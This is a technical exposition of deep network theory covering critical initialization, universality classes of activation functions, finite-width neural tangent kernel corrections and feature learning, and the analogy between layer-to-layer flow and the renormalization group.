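The calculation works for any smooth activation function that is zero at $z = 0$ and has a nonzero slope there. Let $\sigma_1$, $\sigma_2$ and $\sigma_3$ be its first three derivatives at zero. The critical settings are $C_b = 0$ and $C_W = 1/\sigma_1^2$, and the recursion becomes

$$K^{(\ell+1)} = K^{(\ell)} + a\,(K^{(\ell)})^2 + \dots, \qquad a = \frac{\sigma_3}{\sigma_1} + \frac{3}{4}\left(\frac{\sigma_2}{\sigma_1}\right)^2 .$$

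If $a$ is negative, the variance $K$ approaches $1/(|a|L)$ at large depth $L$. For tanh, $a$ is −2, and for the sine function it is −1, so a sine network ends up with twice the variance of a tanh network at the same large depth.

The fourth and fifth derivatives first appear in the $K^3$ term. Because $K$ is of order $1/L$, that term is smaller than the $K^2$ term by a factor of order $1/L$, and its effect on $K$ becomes negligible in deep layers. Two activation functions with the same first three derivatives at zero therefore have indistinguishable single-input kernels in a deep enough critical network. "Universality" here means that $K$ decays as the same power of $L$ for every function in the class, although the coefficient depends on the function.

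An activation function can be designed so that the variance falls like $1/\sqrt{L}$ instead of $1/L$. This happens when $\sigma_2$ and $\sigma_3$ balance so that $a = 0$, and the next coefficient is negative. Because the balance has to be exact, one should expect the $1/L$ law for an arbitrary function with negative $a$.

### GELU and Swish

Some smooth functions have a positive $a$, so the fixed point at zero repels the variance. Two well-known examples, both smoothed versions of the ReLU, are Swish (also called SiLU), defined as $z/(1+e^{-z})$, and GELU, defined as $z$ times the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is less than $z$. Both have slope 1/2 at zero, so the critical setting there is $C_W = 4$. The coefficient $a$ is 3/4 for Swish and about 1.9 for GELU. With these settings, a weak signal grows slowly at first and then exponentially.

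Roberts and Yaida found that each function also has a critical point at a nonzero variance, with quite different values of $C_W$ and $C_b$. They call these points half-stable because the variance moves towards the fixed point from one side and away from it on the other. For Swish, a variance slightly below the fixed point moves towards it and a variance slightly above moves away. For GELU, the two sides are reversed. The variance doesn't move far in either case, because an ordinary stable fixed point lies nearby, at about 14.5 for Swish and 3.2 for GELU.

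| Activation function | Fixed point $K^*$ | $C_b$ | $C_W$ | Variance at large depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | any | 0 | 1 | constant |
| ReLU | any | 0 | 2 | constant |
| tanh | 0 | 0 | 1 | about $1/(2L)$ |
| Sine | 0 | 0 | 1 | about $1/L$ |
| Swish | 14.32 | 0.555 | 1.988 | nearly constant close to $K^*$ |
| GELU | 3.56 | 0.173 | 1.983 | nearly constant close to $K^*$ |
| Sigmoid, softplus, $z^2$, $z^3$ | none | – | – | no critical setting |

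Roberts and Yaida conclude that Swish and GELU are inferior to the ReLU, and they recommend tanh to anyone who wants a smooth function. Their numbers support the weaker conclusion that, at these settings, Swish and GELU behave almost like the ReLU at any depth that people use. A variance 0.1 below the Swish fixed point rises by less than a ten-millionth per layer, which is far less than the random variation between networks of ordinary width. With GELU, the variance drifts about 50 times faster, which is still very slow.

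The choice of initialization constants matters more. With ReLU's settings, $C_W = 2$ and $C_b = 0$, a weak signal in a GELU or Swish network loses half its variance at every layer.

### Crossing from one class to another

Because $a$ is negative for tanh and positive for Swish, some mixture of the two should have $a = 0$ and behave like the ReLU. Lesser and Chowdhury (2026), in *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks*, worked out which one. In their networks each neuron receives either tanh or Swish at random and keeps it permanently. At infinite width, $g(K)$ is then the weighted average of the two functions' own $g(K)$. If a fraction $p$ of the neurons use Swish, the coefficient of $K^2$ is

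$$\tfrac{3}{16}\,p - 2(1-p),$$

which is zero at $p = 32/35$, or about 0.91.

That value holds for very weak signals. In simulations with 500 neurons per layer and an input variance of 1, the variance stayed level at $p \approx 0.83$, and both susceptibilities stayed close to 1. With an input variance of 0.05, the critical fraction rose to about 0.89, closer to the prediction. The mixture thus preserves signal strength as the ReLU does, but its neurons are all smooth. Smoothness matters in applications that need second derivatives, which the ReLU does not have.

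Unlike the book, Lesser and Chowdhury describe the nonzero fixed point of Swish and GELU as stable, and say that variance repelled from zero settles there. But the two fixed points belong to different values of $C_W$ and $C_b$, so there is no reason to expect the variance of a network critical at zero to settle at the other point. In their own simulations, the variance of Swish-dominated networks grows without bound, which agrees with the book.

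### Functions with no critical point

The sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, satisfies the equation for $K$ only at $K = 0$, where it would need $C_b = -4$. The softplus, $\log(1+e^z)$, is another smooth approximation to the ReLU, but it never satisfies the equation. Powers such as $z^2$ and $z^3$ never satisfy it either, because for $z^p$ the ratio of the perpendicular to the parallel susceptibility is $p/(2p-1)$ at every variance, which equals 1 only if $p = 1$.

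The sigmoid fails because it isn't zero at $z = 0$. Subtracting 1/2 fixes this by turning it into a rescaled tanh, which is critical at $C_W = 16$. A similar shift doesn't fix the softplus. Subtracting $\log 2$ gives it a fixed point at zero, but $a = 3/16$, so the variance moves away from that point. Unlike Swish, the softplus has no second critical point.

Roberts and Yaida advise against using any of these functions in deep networks, but note that shallow networks are less affected. They give no experiments to support this because they decided not to include their numerical checks of the formulas.

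### The rectified power unit

The rectified power unit, or RePU, returns $z^p$ for positive $z$ and zero otherwise, where $p$ is a whole number of at least 2 ($p = 1$ gives the ReLU). It is attractive for approximating smooth functions and solving differential equations, but deep RePU networks had proved very hard to train. In *Why Rectified Power Unit Networks Fail and How to Improve It*, Kim and Kang (2024) used the classification to trace this failure to the lack of a critical point.

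For the RePU, the parallel and perpendicular susceptibilities are always in the ratio $(2p-1):p$. With $p = 2$, a network with $\chi_\parallel = 1$ has $\chi_\perp = 2/3$, so different inputs become alike. A network with $\chi_\perp = 1$ has $\chi_\parallel = 3/2$, so signal strengths diverge. The recursion is worse than exponential. Without biases, the next layer's variance is proportional to $K^p$, and therefore

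$$\log\frac{K^{(\ell+1)}}{K^*} = p\,\log\frac{K^{(\ell)}}{K^*}.$$

With $p = 2$, a variance that starts 1% above the fixed point grows to about 27,000 times the fixed-point value after ten layers, and one that starts 1% below shrinks by a similar factor.

Kim and Kang proposed a modified unit, $z(z+1)^p$ for $z$ above −1 and zero below. It passes through zero with a slope of 1, so $C_W = 1$ is critical for very weak signals. But its coefficient $a$ is $3p(2p-1)$, which is 18 for $p = 2$, so the fixed point at zero repels the variance far more strongly than it does with Swish. At $C_W = 1$, the approximate solution

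$$K^{(\ell)} \approx \frac{K^{(1)}}{1 - a K^{(1)} \ell}$$

becomes infinite after about $1/(aK^{(1)})$ layers. A starting variance of 0.001 allows about 56 layers.

The proposed remedy is to shrink the inputs until $aK^{(1)}L$ is about 0.01 and to set $C_W$ slightly below 1. For a 32-layer network with $p = 2$, the starting variance is about 0.00002. This makes the unit usable at a chosen depth, though it still has no stable critical point.

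The experiments matched the prediction about training. On MNIST, with networks of 4 to 32 layers, RePU networks failed with eight or more layers, even with the best initialization that Kim and Kang could find. The modified unit trained at every depth. Kim and Kang also trained networks to solve four differential equations, where the error was the amount by which the output violated the equation. RePU networks worked with three hidden layers and mostly diverged with five. With seven, the error was infinite or undefined before training began. All 72 runs with the modified unit trained without diverging.

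Kim and Kang tried six versions of a residual network, in which extra connections carry signals past some of the layers, on CIFAR-10. The RePU failed in all 18 runs. In one version, the variances at successive activation functions were about 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 35, 100,000 and $2\times10^{13}$, and two steps later the variance was too large for the computer to represent. The modified unit trained reliably only in versions that kept its inputs weak, and it failed in the two standard designs.

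On MNIST the modified unit reached 92–94% accuracy, compared with 95–97% for the ReLU, GELU and Swish. On CIFAR-10, where each network made only five passes through the data, it was 10 to 15 percentage points behind the ReLU. Kim and Kang suspect that its accuracy was lower partly because weak inputs make the network almost linear at the start.

A comparison within the CIFAR-10 experiments supports this suspicion. When the initial signals were equally weak, the accuracy of GELU and Swish networks fell from about 87% to between 62% and 68%. The accuracy of ReLU networks varied by less than five points across all six versions. This is expected because the ReLU is scale invariant, so its shape is the same for weak and strong signals.

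### From random networks to trained ones

These results support using the classification to identify functions that will fail in deep networks without special measures and to help choose initial variances for the rest, but not to rank the functions that can be trained. In the differential-equation experiments, GELU and Swish started from $C_W = 1$ with no biases, so each layer cut the variance to between a quarter and a half of its previous value. They still gave the lowest error in nine of the twelve combinations of equation and depth, probably because seven hidden layers are too few for the shrinking variance to prevent training. ReLU started from its critical setting but failed on all four equations. The equations contain second derivatives, and ReLU's second derivative is zero almost everywhere.

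Lesser and Chowdhury make the stronger claim that the transition between classes has "direct consequences for learned representations". They trained networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. Accuracy was highest at an intermediate mixture of tanh and Swish. The best mixture was fairly close to the critical fraction on MNIST and further from it on Fashion-MNIST.

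In a separate test, networks with four hidden layers were trained with half the training labels replaced by random ones. All the networks eventually memorized the wrong labels, but the ones near the critical mixture kept their accuracy on clean test images longer than tanh-dominated networks did.

Criticality probably does not explain these results. Lesser and Chowdhury say that shallow networks gain little from a precise choice of $p$, because small changes in variance have too few layers to build up. Having two kinds of neuron in one layer may help for other reasons. For example, they suggest that tanh makes memorization harder because it levels off for large inputs. Mixing two functions from the same class would help to separate the explanations, since such a mixture has no critical fraction. Their measurements of loss and accuracy also don't show how the networks represent their inputs,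 since two equally accurate networks can represent them differently.

Kim and Kang measured the four-point vertex $V$ in an ensemble of 100 networks with the modified unit and five hidden layers. It fell towards zero with depth before training and rose with depth afterwards. They interpret the rise as a sign of representation learning. But $V$ measures how much signal strength varies from one network to another, and training could increase that variation without producing any particular feature. They measured $V$ for a single input and did not compare classes.

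The grouping also depends on which property one follows through the layers. *Dynamical Isometry is Achieved in Residual Networks in a Universal Way* (2018) mentions an earlier division into a "Bernoulli" class of piecewise linear functions and a "smooth" class. Ghavasieh (2025), in *Tuning Universality in Deep Neural Networks*, studied how the variance fluctuates randomly from layer to layer at finite width, and counted how many consecutive layers it stayed above a threshold. The lengths of these runs follow a power law whose exponent depends on whether $\sigma(z)^2$ has a term proportional to $z$ near zero. It has no such term if $\sigma(0) = 0$, so tanh and Swish fall into the same group here, although Roberts and Yaida separate them.

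A function's class may also matter less once training is under way. Critical initialization keeps the preactivations in deep layers close to zero, where tanh and sine are almost the same function, so the higher derivatives of tanh have little effect. Training can make preactivations large, and at large values tanh levels off while sine keeps oscillating. Two networks that were statistically alike at initialization can therefore end up computing very different functions.

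Kim and Kang's MNIST results show a related limit. In their theory, the single number $aK^{(1)}L$, which combines starting variance and depth, determines how the variance changes across the layers at initialization. But the largest value of this number at which training succeeded fell as the networks became deeper, so it doesn't determine trainability on its own. Kim and Kang attribute the drop partly to training moving the kernel away from its initial value.

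## Training at finite width: from a fixed kernel to a changing one

The theory so far describes networks before training. To follow training, Roberts and Yaida use a second kernel, the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which describes how a training step on one input changes the output for another. At infinite width this kernel never changes, and the network learns no features. At finite width it changes by an amount of order $1/n$, and they work out the consequences in the last part of their book.

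### One step of gradient descent

Take a network with a single output $z(x)$, parameters $\theta_\mu$ (all the weights and biases, numbered by $\mu$) and training examples $x_a$ with targets $y_a$. The error on example $a$ is $e_a = z(x_a) - y_a$, and training tries to reduce the loss, here half the sum of the squared errors. Gradient descent moves each parameter a little in the direction that reduces the loss fastest:

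$$\Delta\theta_\mu = -\eta \sum_a e_a\,\frac{\partial z(x_a)}{\partial \theta_\mu},$$

where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. If the step is small, the output for any input $x$ changes by the sum of $\Delta\theta_\mu$ times $\partial z(x)/\partial\theta_\mu$, which gives

$$\Delta z(x) = -\eta \sum_a H(x,x_a)\,e_a, \qquad H(x,x') = \sum_\mu \frac{\partial z(x)}{\partial\theta_\mu}\,\frac{\partial z(x')}{\partial\theta_\mu}.$$

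The function $H$ is the NTK. Suppose $x_a$ is a training photograph and $x$ is a new one. If $H(x,x_a)$ is large and positive, correcting the output for the training photograph moves the output for the new one in the same direction. If it is zero, the network learns nothing about the new photograph from the training one. The target appears only in the error, while $H$ depends on the architecture and the current parameters.

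### Why the kernel freezes

A network with one hidden layer and a one-number input shows what happens as the width grows. Write it as

$$z(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\,\sigma(w_i x),$$

with every $a_i$ and $w_i$ drawn from a Gaussian of variance 1. Taking the derivatives gives

$$H(x,x') = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\sigma(w_ix)\,\sigma(w_ix') + a_i^2\,\sigma'(w_ix)\,\sigma'(w_ix')\,x x'\Big].$$

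Like the average in the recursion for $K$, this average over neurons is the same for every random draw at infinite width.

Each derivative of $z$ has a factor of $1/\sqrt n$, so one training step moves each parameter by an amount of order $1/\sqrt n$. With 10,000 neurons, that is about a hundredth of the parameter's starting size. The output still changes by order 1, because the small changes in all the neurons add up. The kernel changes by only about $1/n$. Each neuron's term in the kernel average shifts by about $1/\sqrt n$, but the sign of the shift depends on the sign of $a_i$, which is random, so the shifts mostly cancel.

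Jacot and colleagues introduced the kernel in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) and proved that in the infinite-width limit it converges to a fixed function $\Theta$ and stays constant throughout training. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) reaches the same conclusion by estimates like the one above. Researchers call training with an almost constant NTK "lazy" because each parameter barely moves.

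The result depends on how the parameters scale with width. The usual parameterization omits the factor $1/\sqrt n$ in front and gives the $a_i$ variance $1/n$ instead. Both versions compute the same random functions before training, but the survey *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022) points out that the NTK of the usual version grows without limit as the network widens. Roberts and Yaida keep the usual version and divide each weight's learning rate by the width of the previous layer, which has the same effect as the factor $1/\sqrt n$. Dividing a single learning rate for all parameters by $n$ would also keep the steps finite, but it would leave the biases almost untrained. Under some other scalings, features evolve even at infinite width.

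### How the kernel depends on depth

In deeper networks, the infinite-width NTK for a single input follows a recursion like the one for $K$:

$$\Theta^{(\ell+1)} = \lambda_b + \lambda_W\,g(K^{(\ell)}) + \chi_\perp\,\Theta^{(\ell)}.$$

Here $\lambda_b$ and $\lambda_W$ are the relative learning rates of the biases and the weights, and $g(K)$ is again the average of $\sigma(z)^2$. The first two terms come from the parameters of the new layer. The last term is the contribution of the earlier layers multiplied by the perpendicular susceptibility $\chi_\perp$. When gradients vanish, this contribution shrinks exponentially with depth. With $\chi_\perp = 0.9$, for example, the first layer's contribution to the NTK of a 50-layer network falls to 0.6% of its original size. This exponential loss disappears at criticality.

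Roberts and Yaida go further and require that no layer dominate even by a power of the depth. A critical ReLU network meets this condition with the same learning rates in every layer. In a critical tanh network with a single learning rate for all biases, the biases in layer 50 contribute about ten times as much to the output's NTK as those in layer 5. Dividing each layer's bias learning rate by the layer's number removes the imbalance. Roberts and Yaida wonder whether practitioners came to prefer the ReLU partly because it needs no such adjustment.

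### Training as kernel regression

With a constant kernel, the equation for $\Delta z$ is linear in the errors and has an exact solution. If training continues until every error is zero, the final output is

$$z(x) = z_0(x) + \sum_{a,b}\Theta(x,x_a)\,(\Theta^{-1})_{ab}\,\big(y_b - z_0(x_b)\big),$$

where $z_0$ is the output before training and $\Theta^{-1}$ is the inverse of the matrix of kernel values between training examples. This is kernel regression, a much older method that predicts the output for a new input from its similarity to the training examples. Jacot and colleagues showed that errors shrink fastest along the directions in which this matrix has its largest eigenvalues. They suggested this as a reason to stop training early, before the network fits the small-eigenvalue directions.

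In this limit, the same formula describes the outcome of any training method that reaches zero error. Roberts and Yaida show that taking thousands of small steps, training on random batches of examples with a decreasing learning rate, and taking one large step with Newton's method all lead to the same function. Newton's method rescales the step with the inverse kernel matrix, so it can correct all the errors at once. Replacing squared error with another loss also leaves the final function unchanged, provided the new loss has its minimum at the same finite outputs.

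### Why a fixed kernel excludes feature learning

A linear model in statistics has the form $\sum_j w_j\phi_j(x)$. Someone chooses the feature functions $\phi_j$ in advance, and training finds only the weights $w_j$. An infinitely wide network is a model of this type. Its output during training is

$$z(x) = z_0(x) + \sum_\mu (\theta_\mu - \theta_{\mu,0})\,\phi_\mu(x), \qquad \phi_\mu(x) = \frac{\partial z(x)}{\partial\theta_\mu}\bigg|_{\text{start}} .$$

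Each parameter has one feature function, which depends on the random starting values but not on the training data. The NTK for two inputs is the sum, over all parameters, of the feature function's value at one input times its value at the other.

Suppose two copies of the same infinitely wide random network train on the same photographs, one to tell dogs from cats and the other to tell day from night. Both finish with the features they started with, combined in different proportions. Their hidden layers don't adapt either. Roberts and Yaida calculate how one training step changes the preactivations of the last hidden layer and find that the mean and variance of the change are both of order $1/n$, where $n$ is the width. The individual changes vanish as the width grows, but their combined effect on the output does not.

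*Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams* describes this as only the last layer evolving. That is true of the preactivations, since only the output changes by a finite amount, but the weights of earlier layers still contribute to learning through the NTK. If only the last layer's weights and biases were trained, the kernel would be the covariance $K$ instead of $\Theta$, and the model would use a much smaller set of random features.

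In their chapters on training, Roberts and Yaida use "feature" for the functions $\phi_\mu$ instead of the function that a neuron computes. The two are related because, for a weight, $\phi_\mu$ is the activity of the neuron that feeds the weight, multiplied by a factor from the layers above. But there is one $\phi_\mu$ per parameter, so a network has far more of these features than neurons.

*Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) notes that wide but finite networks trained with a large initial learning rate often do better than the infinite-width NTK predicts. It suggests that a finite network's kernel may evolve to include features that depend on the data. However, a large learning rate could also help in other ways, so the comparison does not identify the cause.

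### Random variation in the kernel

At finite width, the NTK differs between random initializations. The first layer's NTK is the same for every initialization because it depends only on the inputs and the learning rates. From the second layer on, the NTK also depends on random weights and preactivations. Its variance is of order $1/n$ and builds up from layer to layer.

For a deep, critical ReLU network in which only the weights are trained, Roberts and Yaida's formulas imply that the variance of the NTK for a single input is about $11L/(3n)$ times the square of its mean. At width 1,000 and depth 20, a network's NTK therefore typically differs from the mean by about a quarter. ReLU networks that start with unusually strong signals also tend to have a larger NTK, and so to learn faster at a given learning rate. In tanh networks the relative variance also grows like $L/n$, but with a different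 coefficient.

*Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel* proves that in ReLU networks the relative spread of the NTK grows exponentially with $L/n$. For small $L/n$ the exponential is approximately linear, so this is consistent with the book's expansion. The theorem also covers networks whose depth grows in proportion to their width, where the NTK remains random and changes during training even as the width goes to infinity. The kernel therefore freezes when the ratio of depth to width is small, and large width alone is not enough.

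### The differential of the NTK

Random variation alone does not produce feature learning, since a kernel could differ between networks and still stay constant in each one. Feature learning requires the derivatives $\partial z/\partial\theta_\mu$ to change as the parameters move, so it involves second derivatives of the output. Roberts and Yaida collect these in the differential of the NTK, or dNTK:

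$$\mathrm{d}H(x_0;x_1,x_2) = \sum_{\mu,\nu}\frac{\partial^2 z(x_0)}{\partial\theta_\mu\,\partial\theta_\nu}\,\frac{\partial z(x_1)}{\partial\theta_\mu}\,\frac{\partial z(x_2)}{\partial\theta_\nu}.$$

For a single training example $x_a$ with error $e$, one step of gradient descent changes the NTK by

$$\Delta H(x,x') = -\eta\,e\,\big[\mathrm{d}H(x;x',x_a) + \mathrm{d}H(x';x,x_a)\big] + \dots$$

and changes the output by

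$$\Delta z(x) = -\eta\,e\,H(x,x_a) + \tfrac12\,\eta^2e^2\,\mathrm{d}H(x;x_a,x_a) + \dots$$

The change in the kernel depends on the error $e$, and therefore on the target, which is how the data begin to shape the features.

The dNTK also changes, at a rate set by two quantities the book calls the ddNTKs. One combines a third derivative of the output with three first derivatives, and the other combines two second derivatives with two first derivatives.

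The network with one hidden layer shows how large each quantity is. Every derivative of the output, of any order, carries a factor $1/\sqrt n$, and each quantity is a sum over the $n$ neurons. The dNTK has three such factors, so each neuron's term is of order $n^{-3/2}$. Each term also contains an odd power of $a_i$, so its sign is random and the $n$ terms add up to only about $\sqrt n$ times the size of one, giving a total of order $1/n$. The ddNTKs have four factors, so each neuron's term is of order $n^{-2}$. These terms contain even powers of $a_i$ and do not cancel on average, so the total is again of order $1/n$. With five factors the signs are random again, and the total falls to order $1/n^2$.

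| Quantity | Derivatives of the output | What it determines | Typical size |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTK | two first | change in the output | 1 |
| dNTK | one second, two first | change in the NTK | $1/n$, with mean zero |
| ddNTKs | one third and three first, or two second and two first | change in the dNTK | $1/n$ |
| Next differentials | five factors in all | change in the ddNTKs | $1/n^2$ |

To order $1/n$, we can therefore stop at the ddNTKs and treat them as constant. *Notes on Deep Learning Theory* (2020) presents the same structure as a chain of equations in which each quantity sets the rate of change of the one before. The chain is normally infinite, but the width scaling lets us truncate it to a finite system. For general networks, this truncation relies on a conjecture about how the sums involved scale with width.

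The dNTK has zero mean over random draws, but its effects do not average out because it is correlated with the network's initial output, which is part of the error that drives training. After normalization, the effect of the dNTK grows in proportion to $L/n$ for both ReLU-like and tanh-like activation functions. The same ratio therefore controls the non-Gaussianity of the preactivations, the random variation of the NTK and the amount of feature learning.

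### The quadratic model

Because the full calculation is long, Roberts and Yaida first study a simpler model that keeps only the second derivatives. It extends the linear model by one term:

$$z(x) = \sum_j w_j\,\phi_j(x) + \frac12\sum_{j,k}w_j w_k\,\psi_{jk}(x).$$

The $\phi_j$ are feature functions as before. The $\psi_{jk}$, which are small, are meta-feature functions. Both sets are fixed in advance. In a linear model, the feature that belongs to a weight is the derivative of the output with respect to that weight, and the same derivative here gives the effective feature

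$$\phi_j^{\text{eff}}(x) = \phi_j(x) + \sum_k w_k\,\psi_{jk}(x).$$

During training, each effective feature moves away from its initial form by a mixture of meta-features, which the trained weights determine. In a neural network, $w_j$ is the displacement of a parameter from its starting value, and $\phi_j$ and $\psi_{jk}$ are first and second derivatives of the output at the start of training. A network with a million parameters has a million features and about 500 billion distinct meta-features.

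A linear model can predict from the kernel alone, without computing its features explicitly. The quadratic model can also avoid computing its features, using what Roberts and Yaida call a nearly-kernel method. This method needs the kernel, which compares two inputs at a time, and a second function, which compares three and is the counterpart of the dNTK.

### An example with two weights

Take the features $\phi_1 = 1$ and $\phi_2 = x$, and a single meta-feature, $\psi_{12} = \psi_{21} = 0.1x^2$. The model is then

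$$z(x) = w_1 + w_2x + 0.1\,w_1w_2x^2 .$$

Both weights start at zero. There is one training example, $x = 2$ with target 5, so the initial error is $-5$.

At $x = 2$ the two features equal 1 and 2, and the NTK is $1^2 + 2^2 = 5$. With a learning rate of $1/5$, one step of gradient descent changes the weights to $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 2$. Without the meta-feature, training would now be complete, because $1 + 2\times2 = 5$. With it, the output is 5.8. The effective features have become

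$$\phi_1^{\text{eff}} = 1 + 0.2x^2, \qquad \phi_2^{\text{eff}} = x + 0.1x^2 .$$

Training has turned the features from a constant and a straight line into two parabolas, which depend on the target. If the target had been $-5$, the weights would have moved to $-1$ and $-2$, and the parabolas would have curved the other way.

At the training example, the effective features are now 1.8 and 2.4, so the NTK has risen from 5 to $1.8^2 + 2.4^2 = 9$. The dNTK there was initially $2\times0.4\times1\times2 = 1.6$. Half the dNTK, 0.8, is exactly the amount by which the output overshot the target. Twice the dNTK, 3.2, accounts for most of the kernel's rise of 4. The remaining 0.8 comes from products of two second derivatives, which belong to the ddNTKs. The quadratic model neglects these products when the meta-features are small, but in a wide network they are as important as the dNTK. The quadratic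 model therefore illustrates how finite networks learn features but does not give their full correction at order $1/n$.

The overshoot still has to be corrected, and the final weights depend on how we do it. If we take two more large steps, each time recomputing the features and setting the learning rate to 1 divided by the current NTK, the weights end at about 0.84 and 1.78. If we instead train from the beginning with very many tiny steps, they end at about 1.01 and 1.66. Both models fit the training example, but for the input $x = 0$, where the output is $w_1$, the first predicts 0.84 and the second 1.01. Without the meta-feature, both would have predicted 1.

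This example uses an exaggerated change in the kernel to make it easy to see. In a wide network, the relative change is of order $L/n$, so it is usually far smaller than the near doubling here.

### A formula for the trained network

The final chapter of the book carries out the calculation for real multilayer perceptrons, including the ddNTKs, and derives a closed formula for the output of a fully trained network, correct to order $1/n$. The formula starts with the kernel-regression formula and adds corrections built from the network's initial output, the random part of its NTK, its dNTK and its ddNTKs. It depends on the architecture, initialization, training data and learning algorithm.

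The learning algorithm matters because, as the two-weight example shows, when features change during training, the route to zero error affects the network's final features. Roberts and Yaida work out two cases. In the first, the network takes a large Newton step, then a small one that removes the remaining error of order $1/n$. In the second, it takes many small steps of gradient descent. The two cases agree at infinite width but differ at order $1/n$.

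In principle, the formula also applies to a single network, not just the ensemble average, if one computes that network's own NTK and differentials at initialization. In practice, this takes a lot of computation because each ddNTK entry depends on four inputs. With 1,000 training examples, the ddNTKs contain about a trillion numbers for each output.

More simply, a slowly trained network resembles kernel regression with the average of the initial NTK and the trained network's empirical NTK (eNTK). In the two-weight example, the average arises because the features move steadily from their initial to their final form, so the weights effectively respond to features halfway between the two. Kernel regression with these halfway features predicts 1.01 at $x = 0$, which matches slow training. Averaging the kernels instead of the features gives 0.98, and this difference becomes negligible when the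 meta-features are small. For the model trained in three large steps, the averaged kernel predicts about 1.01, far from the model's actual prediction of 0.84.

The summary has other limits. With many training examples, some errors shrink faster than others, which adds further corrections of the same order. The eNTK is also available only after training, so the average describes a trained network but does not predict one. But the eNTK is much easier to compute than the full formula, and it reflects what the network has learned. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) suggests the eigenmodes of the NTK as one possible way to order a language model's features from coarse to fine.

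### The Bayesian version

One can reach a similar conclusion without any training steps by using Bayesian inference to check whether networks that agree with the data tend to have different hidden layers from the rest of the ensemble.

In the simplest case there is one training input. Let $K$ be the variance of each output before we see any data, and let $V$ be the output layer's four-point vertex. In an individual network, the last hidden layer sets the output variance, which differs from $K$ by a random amount with variance $V/n$. After observing the targets $y_i$, the expected value of this network-specific variance shifts by

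$$\frac{V}{2nK^2}\sum_i\big(y_i^2 - K\big),$$

to leading order, where $i$ runs over the outputs. If the targets are larger than expected, networks with stronger hidden activity become more probable. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, $K = 1$, $V = 5$ and a single target of 2, the shift is 0.075, or 7.5%. With several inputs, the formula also compares the product of each pair of targets with the covariance that the ensemble predicted, so the data can change which inputs the hidden layer treats as similar.

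At infinite width the shift is zero, so seeing the data does not change the distribution of the hidden layers. Both the non-Gaussianity and the learning come from $V$, because data about the output can affect beliefs about a hidden layer only if that layer's activity varies between networks. Roberts and Yaida find that the shift is of order $1/n$ in the last hidden layer and of order $1/n^2$ in the one before. They doubt that the method is useful in practice and treat it as a guide for analyzing gradient descent.

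### When the expansion is valid

The $1/n$ corrections describe a network well only if they are small. *Three Mechanisms of Feature Learning in a Linear Network* (2024) states that such results are perturbative and apply when the width is large. This limits their use in a theory of feature learning, because the formulas are most reliable when $L/n$ is small, and then the features have hardly changed. If training replaces most of the initial features, the next terms in the expansion are probably as large as the first, and the formula is no longer reliable.

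Small corrections can also build up during training. In a direction where the kernel has eigenvalue $k$, the error after training time $t$ is $e^{-kt}$ times its original size. A correction to $k$ therefore appears in the exponent, as *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023) points out. If $k$ is 5% lower than expected and $kt$ has reached 10, the remaining error is about 65% larger than predicted. This error is still tiny in absolute terms, so the final predictions may hardly change, but comparisons of training losses across widths could be quite inaccurate.

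The learning rates must also scale with width as described above, and the initialization should be critical. Roberts and Yaida derive the training formulas only for multilayer perceptrons, though they expect their methods to extend to other architectures.

The book prints no plots for the training formulas either. In the preface, Roberts and Yaida say that readers would learn little from a plot of two curves lying on top of each other. Other researchers have since tested some of the NTK corrections numerically. But a plot for the trained-network formula would have shown the value of $L/n$ at which the two curves separate, which a reader needs to judge whether the formula applies to a network of practical size.

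## Whether the flow through layers is a renormalization group

The theory of random and trained networks borrows many terms from physics, such as fixed point, criticality and universality, but each of its results follows from a recursion that one can check without knowing any physics. Renormalization separates the details of a physical system that matter at large scales from those that do not. If a network's layers did exactly the same to its input, we would learn something new about features, because we could in principle use the theory to list which properties of the input survive to the last layer.

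### The case for the analogy

In *Non-Gaussian processes and neural networks at finite widths*, Yaida (2019) followed the kernel $K$, its first finite-width correction, and the four-point vertex $V$ from layer to layer. In physics, a running coupling is an interaction strength whose value depends on the scale of observation. Yaida treated the three quantities as running couplings, with the layer number as the scale, but wrote only that the procedure "closely resembles" renormalization-group (RG) flow.

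Roberts and Yaida's book claims a closer match. In field theory, one splits a field into a part $\phi^+$ that varies quickly in space and a part $\phi^-$ that varies slowly, and then averages over the quick part:

$$e^{-S_{\text{eff}}(\phi^-)} = \int d\phi^+\, e^{-S(\phi^+,\,\phi^-)} .$$

This gives a new action for the slow part alone. For a network, Roberts and Yaida replace the field with the preactivations of all the layers together. Each layer depends only on the one before it, so one can average over the layers in order. If $z$ stands for the preactivations of layer $\ell$ and $z'$ for those of layer $\ell+1$, one step is

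$$p_{\ell+1}(z') = \int dz\; p(z'\,|\,z)\;p_\ell(z) .$$

Repeating this step up to the output gives the recursions for $K$ and $V$. Roberts and Yaida call the result "representation group flow", which has the same initials as "renormalization group".

They also classify couplings as physicists do. A coupling is relevant if it grows along the flow, irrelevant if it shrinks, and marginal if it does neither. Relative to $K^2$, $V$ grows in proportion to depth, so they call it relevant. If it were irrelevant, networks would behave more like infinitely wide ones as they got deeper, and the Gaussian theory would be enough. The higher derivatives of an activation function correspond to irrelevant details, because their effects fade in deep critical networks.

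### Comparing a network with a magnet

Greenspan and colleagues describe an RG step in physics as coarse-graining followed by rescaling, which re-expresses the remaining variables so that the new description still gives the correct large-scale measurements. The step also relies on a notion of which variables are close together.

In a magnet, scale is a length, so a block 100 atoms across is coarser than one 10 atoms across. A network's layer number orders its variables but does not measure their resolution. Every neuron in the first layer of a multilayer perceptron already receives the whole input, so a neuron in layer 20 does not respond to a larger or blurrier part of a photograph than one in layer 1. Convolutional networks are more like magnets because their deeper neurons draw on larger patches of the image, but the book's recursions are for multilayer perceptrons.

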